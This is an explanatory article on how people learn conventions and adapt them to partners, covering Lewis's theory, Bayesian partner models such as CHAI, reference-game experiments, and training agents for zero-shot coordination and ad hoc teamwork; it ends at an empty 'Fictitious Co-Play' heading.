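# What models of human convention can teach designers of agents that coordinate with strangers

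## Coordination, conventions and unfamiliar partners

In a coordination problem, two or more parties do well if their choices fit together and badly if they don't, and there is more than one way to fit them together. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face such a problem, and so does a kitchen robot that reaches for the same pan as the cook beside it. People solve coordination problems with strangers every day, largely by relying on conventions, the regularities that members of a community expect of one another. An artificial agent that has learned a cooperative task by practising with copies of itself can perform it flawlessly with them and still fail with a newcomer.

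Psychologists have built mathematical models of how people learn a community's conventions and adjust them to a particular partner. Machine-learning researchers have worked separately on agents that coordinate with unfamiliar partners, mostly by changing how and with whom the agents train. Both lines of work bear on which features of human convention learning are worth building into agents.

### Why reasoning alone does not settle the choice

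Ann and Ben want to have dinner together and cannot reach each other. They know two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, and neither cares which one it is as long as the other turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has this game with the following payoffs, Ann's first and Ben's second:

| | Ben goes to Luigi's | Ben goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
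| **Ann goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Ben each want to go where the other goes. To predict where Ben will go, Ann has to work out where he expects her to go, which depends on where he thinks she expects him to go. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis followed this reasoning through higher and higher orders of expectation. A higher-order expectation can justify a lower-order one. For example, if Ann has some reason to believe that Ben expects her at Luigi's, she can conclude that he will go there and go herself, but she needs an expectation like this to start from.

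The payoffs give neither player a reason to choose one restaurant over the other. Swapping the restaurants' names throughout the table leaves it unchanged, so any argument for Luigi's is an equally good argument for Fabio's. Two perfectly rational players with nothing else to go on can do no better than each toss a coin, and they will meet half the time.

An expectation from outside the payoff table helps, even an uncertain one. In the restaurant game, Ann should choose Luigi's as soon as she is more than 50% confident that Ben will. Lewis pointed out that the required confidence rises with the loss from a mismatch. In one of his games, matching on the first option earns 3 and matching on the second earns 1, but a player who takes the first option while the partner takes the second loses 26. The first option is then worth choosing only above 90% confidence, so a player who is 80% sure should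 take the second.

Such expectations can come from an agreement or from salience, when one option stands out and each party expects the other to notice (a focal point). In Lewis's account, the most common source is precedent. For example, if we met at Luigi's last week, we go there again.

### Lewis's definition of a convention

Precedent also works between people who share no history. Someone who has driven all over the United States and seen nearly everyone keep right can infer that an approaching driver has seen much the same, even if the two have never watched the same car. People can therefore use their experience with some members of a community to form expectations about a member they have never met.

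Applying a precedent to a new case relies on people seeing the same similarities. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line went dead, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line goes dead again. The precedent could be that I ring back, or that the original caller does. Lewis observed that countless analogies connect any new case to an old one, and that precedent would be useless if people did not mostly notice the same few. An artificial agent trained on its own may not notice the same ones that people do.

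The telephone example comes from Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade all local calls were cut off after three minutes. A convention developed that the original caller rang back while the other person waited. New residents learned it from others or from experience.

Lewis's full definition concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population that keeps facing the same kind of situation. R is a convention if the following holds in every instance of that situation, and if its holding is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

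1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow R.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Provided that all or all but one follow R, everyone wants everyone to follow it.
5. There is some rival regularity, impossible to combine with R, that everyone would want everyone to follow if all or all but one followed it.

In Oberlin, the called party could have rung back instead, or the older of the two, or whoever came first in the alphabet. Lewis thought these alternatives slightly less convenient, since the caller is more likely to remember the number, but any of them would have worked once enough people followed it. Leaving aside common knowledge, a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem that another regularity would also have solved. It persists because each party expects the other to follow it.

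*Convention for One Thought* (2026) says that Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, though critics have disputed nearly every clause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. Some of the criticism matters for agents. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak it by convention, so the parties to a convention need not know that an alternative exists. If he is right, a trained agent can take part in a convention without representing it as one. Cailin O'Connor, and separately Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, with some solutions much more likely to arise than others. That is encouraging for an agent that must guess a stranger's habits, because it can guess the likelier solution. Margaret Gilbert objected to the requirement of conformity,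 using the example of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes even though few members still send them. Lewis's final version allows exceptions, and an agent that works with people will encounter them.

### Self-play and cross-play

Machine learning researchers describe the same problem in different terms. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take next, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Reward is the number the agent receives at each step of a task, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. The best response to a partner, or to a given mixture of partners, is the policy that earns the highest expected total reward with them.

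The standard formal setting is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a cooperative game in which each agent sees only part of the state. At every step, each agent receives an observation and chooses an action based on its own history. The actions together determine the next state and a single reward that all agents share. J(π₁, π₂) denotes the expected total reward of a pair of policies. The restaurant game is the smallest case, with one step and nothing to observe. In longer games, an agent often has to infer what it can't see from what its partner does, and the meaning of an action can then become a convention.

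In self-play, an agent's partners are copies of itself or agents trained along with it, and training searches for the pair (π₁, π₂) with the highest J. Cross-play scores agents by pairing π₁ from one training run with π₂ from another run or another method, then computing J for the mixed pair.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the gap with robots that meet head on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. If a smooth pass scores 1 and a crash scores 0, a training run that settles on "both swerve right" gets a perfect 1, and so does a run that settles on "both swerve left". But a robot from the first run will crash into a robot from the second. Each run settles on left or right by chance, so robots from separate runs crash half the time, the same odds as in the restaurant game. Slowing down might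 be safer with a stranger, but if it takes longer, training with a copy gives a robot no reason to do it.

Each robot is the best response to the partner it trained with, so neither is badly trained, but the perfect score doesn't measure how well either would do with any other partner.

The weakness did not show while self-play was producing superhuman players of chess, go and poker. In a two-player zero-sum game, all optimal policies do equally well against an optimal opponent, and an agent gains from its opponent's mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst, expects 3 points, and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, it assumes the human will choose the best branch, expects 8 points, and gets 1 when the human chooses the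 other branch. Partners that train together can also develop signals that no outsider would understand. The paper cites agents for the card game Hanabi that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Researchers have posed the problem of the unfamiliar partner in two main ways. The older is ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement, usually with time to learn about them during play. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". Their human model was pick-up football, where a good player can join strangers whose language she doesn't speak, judge within minutes how strong they are, and take the position that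 suits the team.

They also specified a test for comparing two agents. An evaluator draws a task, draws a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, and removes one member at random. Each agent in turn fills the gap, and the evaluator records the team's score. After many repetitions, the agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. A different pool could reverse the ranking, so the choice of teammates matters as much as the choice of task.

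*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions common to this work. The learner cannot arrange anything with its teammates beforehand. It cannot reprogram them, although its actions may influence theirs and they may be learning too. The learner and its teammates all share a goal, though each may also have private aims.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating, from the first move, with a partner one has never met or trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with the example of several firms that build self-driving cars independently. The cars will meet in traffic, but the firms cannot agree in advance how the cars will behave, so the problem is which training method they should all adopt. Treutlein and colleagues reconstruct a procedure from this example. Each designer trains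 a full team with the agreed method and keeps only one agent, and these agents then play together for a single episode.

Hu and colleagues distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork in two ways. A zero-shot agent has no time to adapt its policy to what its partner does, and its partner's designer was also preparing for strangers. The second difference changes what counts as a good solution, because designers of zero-shot agents can look for behaviour that all of them would arrive at separately. An ad hoc agent must instead fit whatever habits its teammates have, including bad ones.

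Researchers disagree about whether zero-shot coordination is a kind of ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as a special case, but *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) places it outside ad hoc teamwork.

Working with people resembles ad hoc teamwork more than zero-shot coordination. People bring the habits of their community and have not been optimised to work with unfamiliar agents, and a shared task usually lasts long enough for each side to learn something about the other. In the first few moves, though, the agent has no evidence about this particular person, so it is no better placed than a zero-shot agent, except that it may know something about people in general. Hu and colleagues concede that if one could accurately predict what a person would do, zero-shot coordination with people would reduce to learning a best response. Designers of language-model agents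 face the same problem. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) has such agents work together in ordinary language with no agreed protocol, which tests whether they have developed the skill of ad hoc teamwork without being trained for it.

### Revising a belief about a partner

An agent that has time to learn needs a way of combining what it expected with what it sees. Bayes' rule is the usual one. The agent starts with a set of partner types, each a hypothesis about how a partner behaves. The prior is the probability it gives each type before seeing the partner act. The likelihood is the probability that a partner of a given type would do what the agent has just seen. Multiply the two for each type, divide by the sum over all types, and the result is the posterior, the revised probability:

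P(type | behaviour) = P(behaviour | type) × P(type) ÷ sum of the same product over all types

In an example with invented figures, a newcomer moves to Oberlin, where four residents in five follow the rule that the original caller rings back after a call is cut off, and one in five follows the rule that the called party does. Everyone mistakenly does the opposite of their rule one time in ten. The newcomer rings a neighbour, the line goes dead, and the neighbour rings back.

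| | Original caller rings back | Called party rings back |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of what the neighbour did | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Posterior | 0.31 | 0.69 |

This one observation has reversed the newcomer's prior expectation, so next time the newcomer should wait for this neighbour to ring. Some doubt should remain, because 31% of the residents who ring back once in this way have done so by mistake. A second observation of the same kind would raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.95.

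The prior in the table is a population-level belief about what to expect of a partner the newcomer has not yet met. The posterior is a belief about a specific partner. Mirsky and colleagues report that Bayesian updating is the dominant way of identifying a teammate's type, and that researchers commonly give every type the same prior probability. In Oberlin, an equal prior would make the newcomer's first predictions worse. A newcomer who knows the town can expect a neighbour to wait with probability 0.74 on the very first call, compared with 0.5 for one with an equal prior. The equal prior would also jump to 0.90 after the single observation, which is too high for a town where most people follow the other rule. Hierarchical Bayesian models of human convention, such as the one Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) propose in *From partners to populations*, add a level at which experience with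 each partner also revises the prior for the next.

### Three test settings

Most of the relevant evidence comes from three tasks.

Psychologists favour the repeated reference game, in which a speaker and a listener see the same set of pictures, often abstract figures with no ready name. The speaker describes one picture for the listener to pick out, and the same pictures recur over many rounds. Hawkins and colleagues recount that a description such as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" can shrink to "martini" within three to six repetitions. In a classic version from 1992, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Listeners failed to understand only about 2.3% of the time, so the speakers were judging well how much detail each listener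 needed.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack earns a point, so a perfect score is 25. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or number and points out every matching card in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of a limited supply of tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that fits no stack, the team loses one of its three shared lives, and the game ends when the third is gone. Because hints are scarce, good players infer more from them than their literal content, and how much more they infer depends on convention.

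Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a cramped kitchen. In Carroll and colleagues' simplified research version, two players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, earning a shared reward of 20. Each player can move in four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. The researchers score each pair over 400 time steps. In one of the five kitchen layouts, the players mainly have to avoid bumping into each other. In another, neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

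Carroll and colleagues describe a situation in which one soup is ready and a second pot still needs onions. Given the layout, the quickest plan is for the human to fetch an onion while the agent plates the soup, but the human is standing next to the dishes and will probably pick one up. An agent that expects the human to play optimally also goes for a dish, so neither of them fetches an onion.

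## How people generalise from one partner to a community

The newcomer to Oberlin knew from the start that four residents in five let the original caller ring back. People seldom know such a figure and have to estimate it from the few members of a community they have dealt with, any of whom may be unusual. If the first neighbour rings back, a newcomer without that figure can't tell whether the neighbour is following the town's custom or her own habit.

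People share some word meanings with a whole community and others with only one partner. An English speaker can order an espresso in any American café and expect roughly the same drink, but close friends use nicknames and shorthand that outsiders can't follow. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave so much weight to the meanings two people settle between themselves as they talk that he concluded "there is no such thing as a language". Many computational models of how conventions spread instead give each agent one vocabulary to use with everybody. Hawkins and colleagues built a model that includes both kinds of meaning, called CHAI (continual hierarchical adaptation through inference).

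### A lexicon for each partner

CHAI describes two people playing a reference game. A lexicon, written φ, states which objects each word applies to. With two words and two objects, and each word naming one object, there are four possible lexicons, including two in which both words name the same object. The speaker doesn't know partner k's actual lexicon, φₖ, so she gives each possible lexicon a probability. A doctor may be similarly unsure whether a new patient will understand "sclerotic aorta", though she can be far more confident about "dog".

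The level above the individual lexicons, Θ, describes how lexicons vary across the community. For any one word, Θ gives the probability of each meaning the word might have. If Θ is (0.8, 0.2), four in five members use the word for the first object and one in five uses it for the second. The speaker is uncertain about Θ too, so she forms her population-level belief about a stranger by averaging over the possible values of Θ.

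### Choosing words under uncertainty

The speaker begins by imagining a simple listener who hears an utterance u and picks at random among the objects it applies to:

L₀(o | u, φ) ∝ 1 if u applies to o under φ, and 0 otherwise

L₀(o | u, φ) is the probability that this listener picks object o. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The value of an utterance to a speaker who wants the listener to pick o is then

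U(u; o, φ) = (1 − w) · log L₀(o | u, φ) − w · c(u)

Here c(u) is the cost of the utterance (in the simulations, this is its number of words), and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much brevity matters. The logarithm is 0 when the listener is certain to pick the right object and falls steeply as the chance of picking it approaches 0, so misleading the listener is much worse than leaving him to guess.

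Since the speaker doesn't know her partner's lexicon, she averages this value over all the lexicons he might have:

S(u | o) ∝ exp{α · Σ P(φₖ) · U(u; o, φₖ)}

S(u | o) is the probability that she says u when the target is o, P(φₖ) is her current belief that partner k has lexicon φₖ, and the sum runs over every possible φₖ. The number α determines how reliably she says the highest-scoring u, from choosing at random when α = 0 to nearly always saying it when α is high.

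The listener averages in the same way:

L(o | u) ∝ exp{α · Σ P(φₖ) · log S₁(u | o, φₖ)}

S₁(u | o, φₖ) is the probability that a speaker who knew the lexicon φₖ would say u to refer to object o. It is proportional to exp{α · U(u; o, φₖ)}. The listener therefore favours the object that a sensible speaker would have described with those words.

Hawkins and colleagues use these equations to explain why first descriptions are long. Suppose a speaker has two words for the target and thinks each has a 55% chance of meaning the target to her partner. If she uses both, there is a 30% chance that both point to the target, a 20% chance that both point to the wrong object, and a 50% chance that they contradict each other. In the model, a listener ignores a contradictory description and guesses. A second word therefore reduces the risk of misleading him from 45% to 20%.

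The table below shows the two scores, calculated with the cost weight from their simulations (w = 0.24) and an invented 1% chance that a misled listener picks the target anyway.

| Chance that each word means the target to the partner | Score of one word | Score of two words |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −1.81 | −1.45 |
| 95% | −0.41 | −0.54 |

Two words work better than one at first, but once the speaker is about 89% sure of each word, the second is no longer worth the effort. In 1,000 simulated pairs, the average description shortened from about 1.5 words to about 1, a simplified version of how "a martini glass in a wire stand" becomes "martini".

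Speakers seem to need evidence that a partner has understood before they shorten their descriptions. Krauss and Weinheimer found in 1966 that speakers shortened their descriptions even when the listener could not talk and they received only sparse signs of success, but kept them long when the signs indicated repeated mistakes. In a 1992 study by Hupet and Chantraine, people described the same pictures repeatedly for somebody to read later, and their descriptions did not shrink. Two simpler explanations are that people tend to repeat words they have just heard and that they tend to repeat what has worked. These explain the shortening less well, because either tendency would preserve the long description.

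### Learning about the partner and the community at once

At the end of each round, both players learn which object was the target and which one the listener picked. Let Dₖ be the record of all rounds with partner k. Bayes' rule then revises the beliefs about this partner and about the community together:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

P(Θ) is the agent's prior belief about the community. P(φₖ | Θ) is the probability that a member of a community described by Θ has lexicon φₖ. P(Dₖ | φₖ) is the likelihood of partner k's behaviour under that lexicon, which listeners compute from S₁ and speakers from L₀. In the simulations, older rounds can also have less weight than recent ones.

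Because S₁ describes a helpful speaker, a listener can learn from words his partner didn't use. If she calls the circle by the second word, the first word probably means something else.

To get a partner-specific belief, the agent adds up the joint probabilities over all values of Θ. To get a belief about the community, it adds them up over the lexicons of everyone it has met:

P(φₖ | Dₖ) = ∫ P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) dΘ

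P(Θ | D) = Σ P(φ, Θ | D)

In the second line, D is the record of all partners so far, φ without a subscript stands for all their lexicons together, and the sum runs over every combination of lexicons they might have.

The simulations with several partners also need a starting belief about Θ. Hawkins and colleagues use

φₖ(u) ~ Categorical(Θ), Θ ~ Dirichlet(λ · a)

The first part says that partner k's meaning for word u is a random draw with the probabilities listed in Θ. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way of expressing uncertainty about such a list. Its weights, a, give the share of the community expected to use each meaning, and its concentration, λ, determines how firmly the agent holds to those shares. Hawkins and colleagues set λ to 2 and put a further prior on the weights. If one simplifies by fixing the weights at one half each, the belief about a stranger has an easy formula.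 After n partners whose meanings the agent knows for certain, n₁ of whom use the first meaning,

P(a stranger uses the first meaning) = (λ · a₁ + n₁) ÷ (λ + n) = (1 + n₁) ÷ (2 + n)

The agent starts as if it had already met two people, one who shared the meaning and one who didn't. It estimates the chance that a stranger shares the meaning at 0.50 before meeting anyone, 0.67 after one partner who uses it, 0.75 after two and 0.80 after three.

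This formula counts partners, so once the agent is sure what a partner means by the word, further rounds with that partner make no difference. For an invented example of what happens while the agent is still learning about its first partner, suppose that people who have the first meaning use the word that way nine times in ten, and people who have the other meaning use it that way one time in ten.

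| Uses seen from the first partner | Belief that this partner has the first meaning | Belief that a stranger has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.67 |

The agent can become arbitrarily confident about its first partner, but its belief about a stranger cannot exceed 0.67 until it meets someone else.

The model also distinguishes not knowing how people use a word from knowing that they use it differently. If the second partner uses the word for the other object, the agent's belief that a stranger will use the first meaning returns to 0.50. A third partner who uses the first meaning then raises it only to 0.60, whereas the first partner raised it to 0.67. The agent gives less weight to the new example because it has learned that the community is mixed.

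Children seem to make such allowances. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which young children were wary of generalising from a speaker who called a ball a "dog". Their model also predicts that a child could keep calling it a dog with that speaker while expecting everyone else to call it a ball.

### What happens when the partner changes

CHAI uses partial pooling, in which evidence about one partner informs the agent's expectations about others, but the agent doesn't treat all partners as the same. Two simpler options are complete pooling, where the agent has a single lexicon for everybody and revises it after every interaction, and no pooling, where it keeps a separate lexicon for each partner and starts afresh with each new one.

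The table continues the invented example. The agent has seen its first partner use the word three times and now meets a new partner. Each entry is the agent's belief that its current partner gives the word the first meaning.

| | Complete pooling | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| On meeting the second partner | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| After the second partner uses the word once for the other object | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
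| On meeting a fourth partner, if the first three agreed | over 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With complete pooling, the second partner would have to contradict the first partner four times before the agent changed its expectations. With no pooling, the agent changes them at once, but it has learned nothing that could help with the fourth partner. With partial pooling, it adjusts nearly as quickly and still benefits from experience.

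Complete pooling predicts that a speaker will keep using her short labels when the listener changes. No pooling predicts that she will go back to the same long description with each new listener. Partial pooling predicts that she will lengthen her descriptions for a new listener, but by less as she meets more members of the community.

In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's study, people returned to long descriptions with a new partner, which counts against complete pooling. But they changed partners only once, so the study can't distinguish no pooling from partial pooling. Fay and colleagues (2010) used a better design, in which each member of a group of eight played a drawing game with all seven others in turn. People started afresh with their first few new partners, as in the earlier study, but with later partners their opening drawings came to resemble those they had settled on before. However,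 the study had only four groups, and drawings are hard to compare.

Hawkins and colleagues simulated groups of four agents, each of which played with the other three in turn, using two objects and four words. Under complete pooling, agreement within pairs dropped from 99% to 85% when partners changed, because some agents persisted with what they had learned from an earlier partner. Under no pooling, agents who were not currently paired agreed hardly more than chance throughout. Agreement spread through the group without any loss within pairs only under partial pooling. When the simulation was repeated over a wide grid of settings for α, w and memory, only partial pooling consistently produced both longer descriptions after a change of partner and shorter opening descriptions by the last partner.

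The pattern also appears without the Dirichlet prior. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) gives each word-object pair a numerical strength, with one Gaussian prior for the community's value and another for how far each partner departs from it. When all partners used the same word for the same object, a simulated listener's first guess was correct about 75% of the time with its fourth partner, up from 50% with its first.

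### An experiment with three partners each

To test the predictions on people, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 participants online and divided them into 23 networks of four. Each person played with the other three members in turn. The pictures were four tangrams, abstract figures made from geometric pieces, and every partner saw the same four. Each pair went through the set four times, swapping roles after each pass, and communicated by typing in a chat box. After every choice, both players saw whether it was correct. Coloured avatars and a waiting screen made it clear when a player had a new partner.

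The authors analysed the logarithm of the number of words, so each coefficient corresponds to a percentage change. The percentages below assume natural logarithms.

| | Coefficient | Approximate change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Each further pass with the same partner | −0.19 | 17% shorter |
| From the last pass with one partner to the first with the next | +0.43 | 54% longer |
| First description, for each new partner | −0.20 | 18% shorter |

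All three effects were highly significant (p < 0.001). The three steps of −0.19 between the four passes total −0.57, and changing partners reversed 0.43 of that. Most of the shortening was therefore specific to the partner, and a smaller part carried over to the next one.

Listeners showed the same pattern. In their 2020 paper on the same participants, Hawkins and colleagues found that listeners' accuracy rose over the course of working with each partner, fell when the partner changed, and started higher with each new partner. The fall is the least certain of these results because it only just reached significance (z = −2).

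People also converged on the same words. Two speakers counted as aligned on a tangram if their descriptions shared at least one content word, which excludes words such as "the" and "both". Alignment within pairs stayed high, while alignment between people who were not currently playing together rose over successive partners (interaction b = −0.85, z = −5.69). Complete pooling predicts a dip within pairs after the first change of partner. There was no sign of one (z = −0.66, p = 0.51), although a study with 23 networks could miss a small dip.

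The experiment supports partial pooling more strongly than it supports CHAI's particular equations. The paper checks whether the model and people change in the same direction, but does not fit the model's numbers to people's behaviour. The simulated vocabularies also had to be tiny, because the computation grows quickly with the number of words. Another model that learned separately about partners and communities might have done just as well.

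### Could practice explain the shorter openings?

By the time people met their third partner, they had already spent 32 rounds on the same four tangrams, so they may simply have got better at describing them. Practice alone can't explain why descriptions grew longer again with each new partner, but practice combined with no pooling can. People would then start from scratch with every partner and open with shorter descriptions only because they had become more skilled.

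Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the length results cannot rule this out, but they point to the words people used. Short descriptions became similar within each network and differed between networks. If everyone had merely learned what makes a good description of a tangram, the networks would have had no reason to diverge. This is good evidence that words passed from one partner to the next, but it doesn't show how much of the 18% comes from transfer and how much from practice. To find out, they suggest adding unrelated filler rounds or varying the time with each partner.

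A further complication is that the new partners had been practising too. People can reasonably be brief with an experienced player even without expecting him to know any particular label. The paper notes that generalisation may depend on such beliefs, and that people might behave differently in a community with many novices.

A later experiment holds practice constant. Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Respect the code*, added a layer to the model for social groups:

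P(Θ, G, φₖ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | G) · P(G | Θ) · P(Θ)

G describes the lexicons of the partner's group, and Θ now describes how groups vary within the wider population. After dealing with several members of one group, an agent should expect their shorthand to work with another member but should be more cautious with outsiders.

The researchers assigned each network of four to a red or a blue team at random. People played with their three teammates and then wrote descriptions of the same tangrams for a future member of each team. In the 33 networks that finished, people averaged 8.0 words for their own team and 8.9 for the other (p = 0.001). The same people wrote both sets after the same amount of practice, so practice can't explain the difference.

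But the difference is small. For comparison, people's opening descriptions had averaged 9.4 words for their first partner, 8.3 for their second and 7.3 for their third. The model predicts that a new teammate will get a description at least as short as the third partner's, but people wrote longer ones. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a team colour may not have been a convincing sign of a community, and that people may have doubted whether an imagined future teammate would know the labels.

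The extra words did little to help readers. 500 people who had not taken part tried to match the descriptions to the tangrams. Descriptions written for outsiders were slightly easier to understand, but only if the writer had addressed the outsiders first (p = 0.044). A test of whether the order mattered was inconclusive.

Effects may be larger when there is a real difference in knowledge between groups. In a 1987 study by Isaacs and Clark, people who had lived in New York described pictures of its landmarks to people who had never been there, and vice versa. After a few remarks they could tell whether their partner knew the city, and they adjusted their descriptions to suit.

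### Shared conventions without beliefs about the community

Another objection is that the convergence in the tangram experiment may not depend on beliefs about a community. In *Establishing conventional communication systems*, Barr (2004) simulated agents that converged even though they did not distinguish between partners and had no concept of a community. Barr was challenging Lewis's claim that conventions depend on common knowledge.

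Each agent had four meanings, four signals and a rule for matching them. In every round, the agents formed pairs and one member of each pair signalled all four meanings to the other. Both learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. In one version, the agents were small neural networks, which strengthened links that had worked and weakened those that had failed. In all 100 runs at each population size, the agents ended up with a single shared system. Populations of 100 took about 92 rounds on average, and populations of 10,000 took 178, by which time no agent could have met more than 2% of the others.

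These results come from the learning rates that worked best in an earlier search. In that search, only 28% of the settings produced even one success in ten runs.

In the second version, an agent whose signal failed would sometimes switch to another, depending on how well the failed signal had worked in the rounds the agent remembered. Populations of 100 converged fastest when agents remembered only the previous two rounds, and never converged in the time allowed when they remembered more than ten, because old evidence is misleading when everyone is changing their habits. Populations of 1,000 never converged if agents met at random. When each agent dealt mainly with about nine neighbours, 85% of runs converged, compared with 44% for neighbourhoods of 27. The neural networks did better with wider contact, so the benefit of small neighbourhoods depends on how the agents learn. Populations that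 failed to agree on one system still formed regional dialects.

Barr therefore shows that a community can arrive at a convention even when none of its members has any idea what the community does. So convergence is weak evidence for CHAI, and the case for a population-level belief must rest on how people behave when their partner changes. Barr's agents treat a new partner exactly like the old one, whereas people lengthen their descriptions for a new partner, but by less as they get to know the group. Barr does not deny that people have knowledge about their communities, and cites evidence that they are quite good at estimating what others know. Barr claims only that conventions can arise without this knowledge, and that a sense of belonging to a community may come after the shared habits.

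### Conventions as fine as the task requires

Barr's agents also had the same four meanings throughout, whereas people have to settle which things deserve a name. Most people have no names for the individual trees in their gardens, though a few famous trees have names, such as the giant sequoia General Sherman.

In a 1996 study by Brennan and Clark, speakers called a shoe "the shoe" when it was the only one among the pictures. When the other pictures were also shoes, they switched to something like "the pennyloafer", and many kept the longer name after the other shoes had gone.

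CHAI predicts that partners will settle on the most general words that still identify the target. It assumes that people prefer small vocabularies, and a listener who trusts the speaker to be helpful will infer that her word doesn't also apply to the other objects on display. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 127 pairs who had to communicate about eight objects using invented words such as "niwa". In the fine condition, the display always included an object that differed from the target only in a small detail, such as a lighter shade of blue. The coarse condition never included such an object, and a third condition sometimes did.

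By the end of 96 rounds, most pairs understood each other well. Pairs in the coarse condition used an average of 5.5 different words per block, compared with 8.3 in the fine condition. When asked afterwards what each word meant, participants in the coarse condition reported 2.3 words that covered two objects, and those in the fine condition reported almost none (0.04). Pairs who saw the mixture were much closer to the fine condition, with 7.9 words per block and 0.47 words that covered two objects, so an occasional need for a distinction was enough for most people to give it a word.

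## Training with a population of artificial partners

People form their expectations of strangers from the partners they have already met. Designers can give an agent similar experience by training it with a partner population, a set of simulated partners that behave in different ways. This training gives the agent expectations about its next partner, even if nobody programmed it to reason about partners.

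### Why a population acts as a prior

Suppose a population has n partners with policies π₁ to πₙ, and the agent meets partner i in a share P(i) of its training episodes. Training then searches for the policy π with the highest average score:

Σ P(i) · J(π, πᵢ)

If the agent has a memory, its next action can depend on the history h, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The same history can arise with several partners. Among all the training episodes that begin with h, partner i accounts for the share

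P(i | h) ∝ P(i) · P(h | i)

P(h | i) is the probability that an episode with partner i begins with history h. This is Bayes' rule, with the mixture of training partners as the prior. The best action after h is the one with the highest average reward across the episodes that begin with h. A Bayesian who started from that prior and knew how each partner behaves would choose the same action. The agent only has to learn which action works best after each history, so it doesn't need to calculate any probabilities.

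In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) call such a best response "Bayes-adaptive" for this reason. They add that it may score lower with a particular partner than a specialist, because it has to use part of the task to work out who the partner is.

Suppose two players choose left or right in each of five rounds and score a point whenever they match. Some partners always choose left and the others always choose right. In training, 90% of partners always choose left, but only half of people do.

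| Agent | Points in training | Points with people |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, always goes left | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Goes left, then switches after a failure | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Trained only with left-going partners | 5.0 | 2.5 |

An agent without memory can't tell its partners apart, so it does best by always going left. An agent with memory can switch to going right if the first round fails, so it matches left-going partners in all five rounds and right-going partners in four.

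The switching agent's prior about people is badly wrong, but this doesn't lower its score here, because even an agent that knew the true split would fail in the first round with half of the people it met. If 90% of people went right, the wrong prior would lower its score from 4.9 points to 4.1.

The agent that trained only with left-going partners never had a reason to learn to switch. If it keeps going left, it matches people in 2.5 rounds on average, and would match them in only 0.5 if 90% of them went right. Leaving out a type of partner therefore hurts performance more than including it in the wrong proportion. Under Bayes' rule, a small prior probability can grow quickly, but a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the partner does.

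Wrong proportions matter more when partners are inconsistent. If every partner departs from its usual side one time in ten, a single right turn lowers the switching agent's belief that its partner usually goes left from 90% to only 50%. The agent needs to see a second right turn before it has good reason to switch, and by then two of the five rounds are over.

The prior also stops changing when training ends. Unless the agent can learn across successive partners, it will have the same expectations of its hundredth partner as of its first. In the model by Hawkins and colleagues, by contrast, agents revise their beliefs about the community with each new partner.

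In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) argue from the Bayesian view that designers who don't know how people will behave should train agents with a diverse set of partners. They also prove that if some partner in the population behaves enough like a given person, the agent's score with that partner sets a lower limit on its score with the person. Much of the later research is about how to make the partners differ.

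### Fictitious Co-Play

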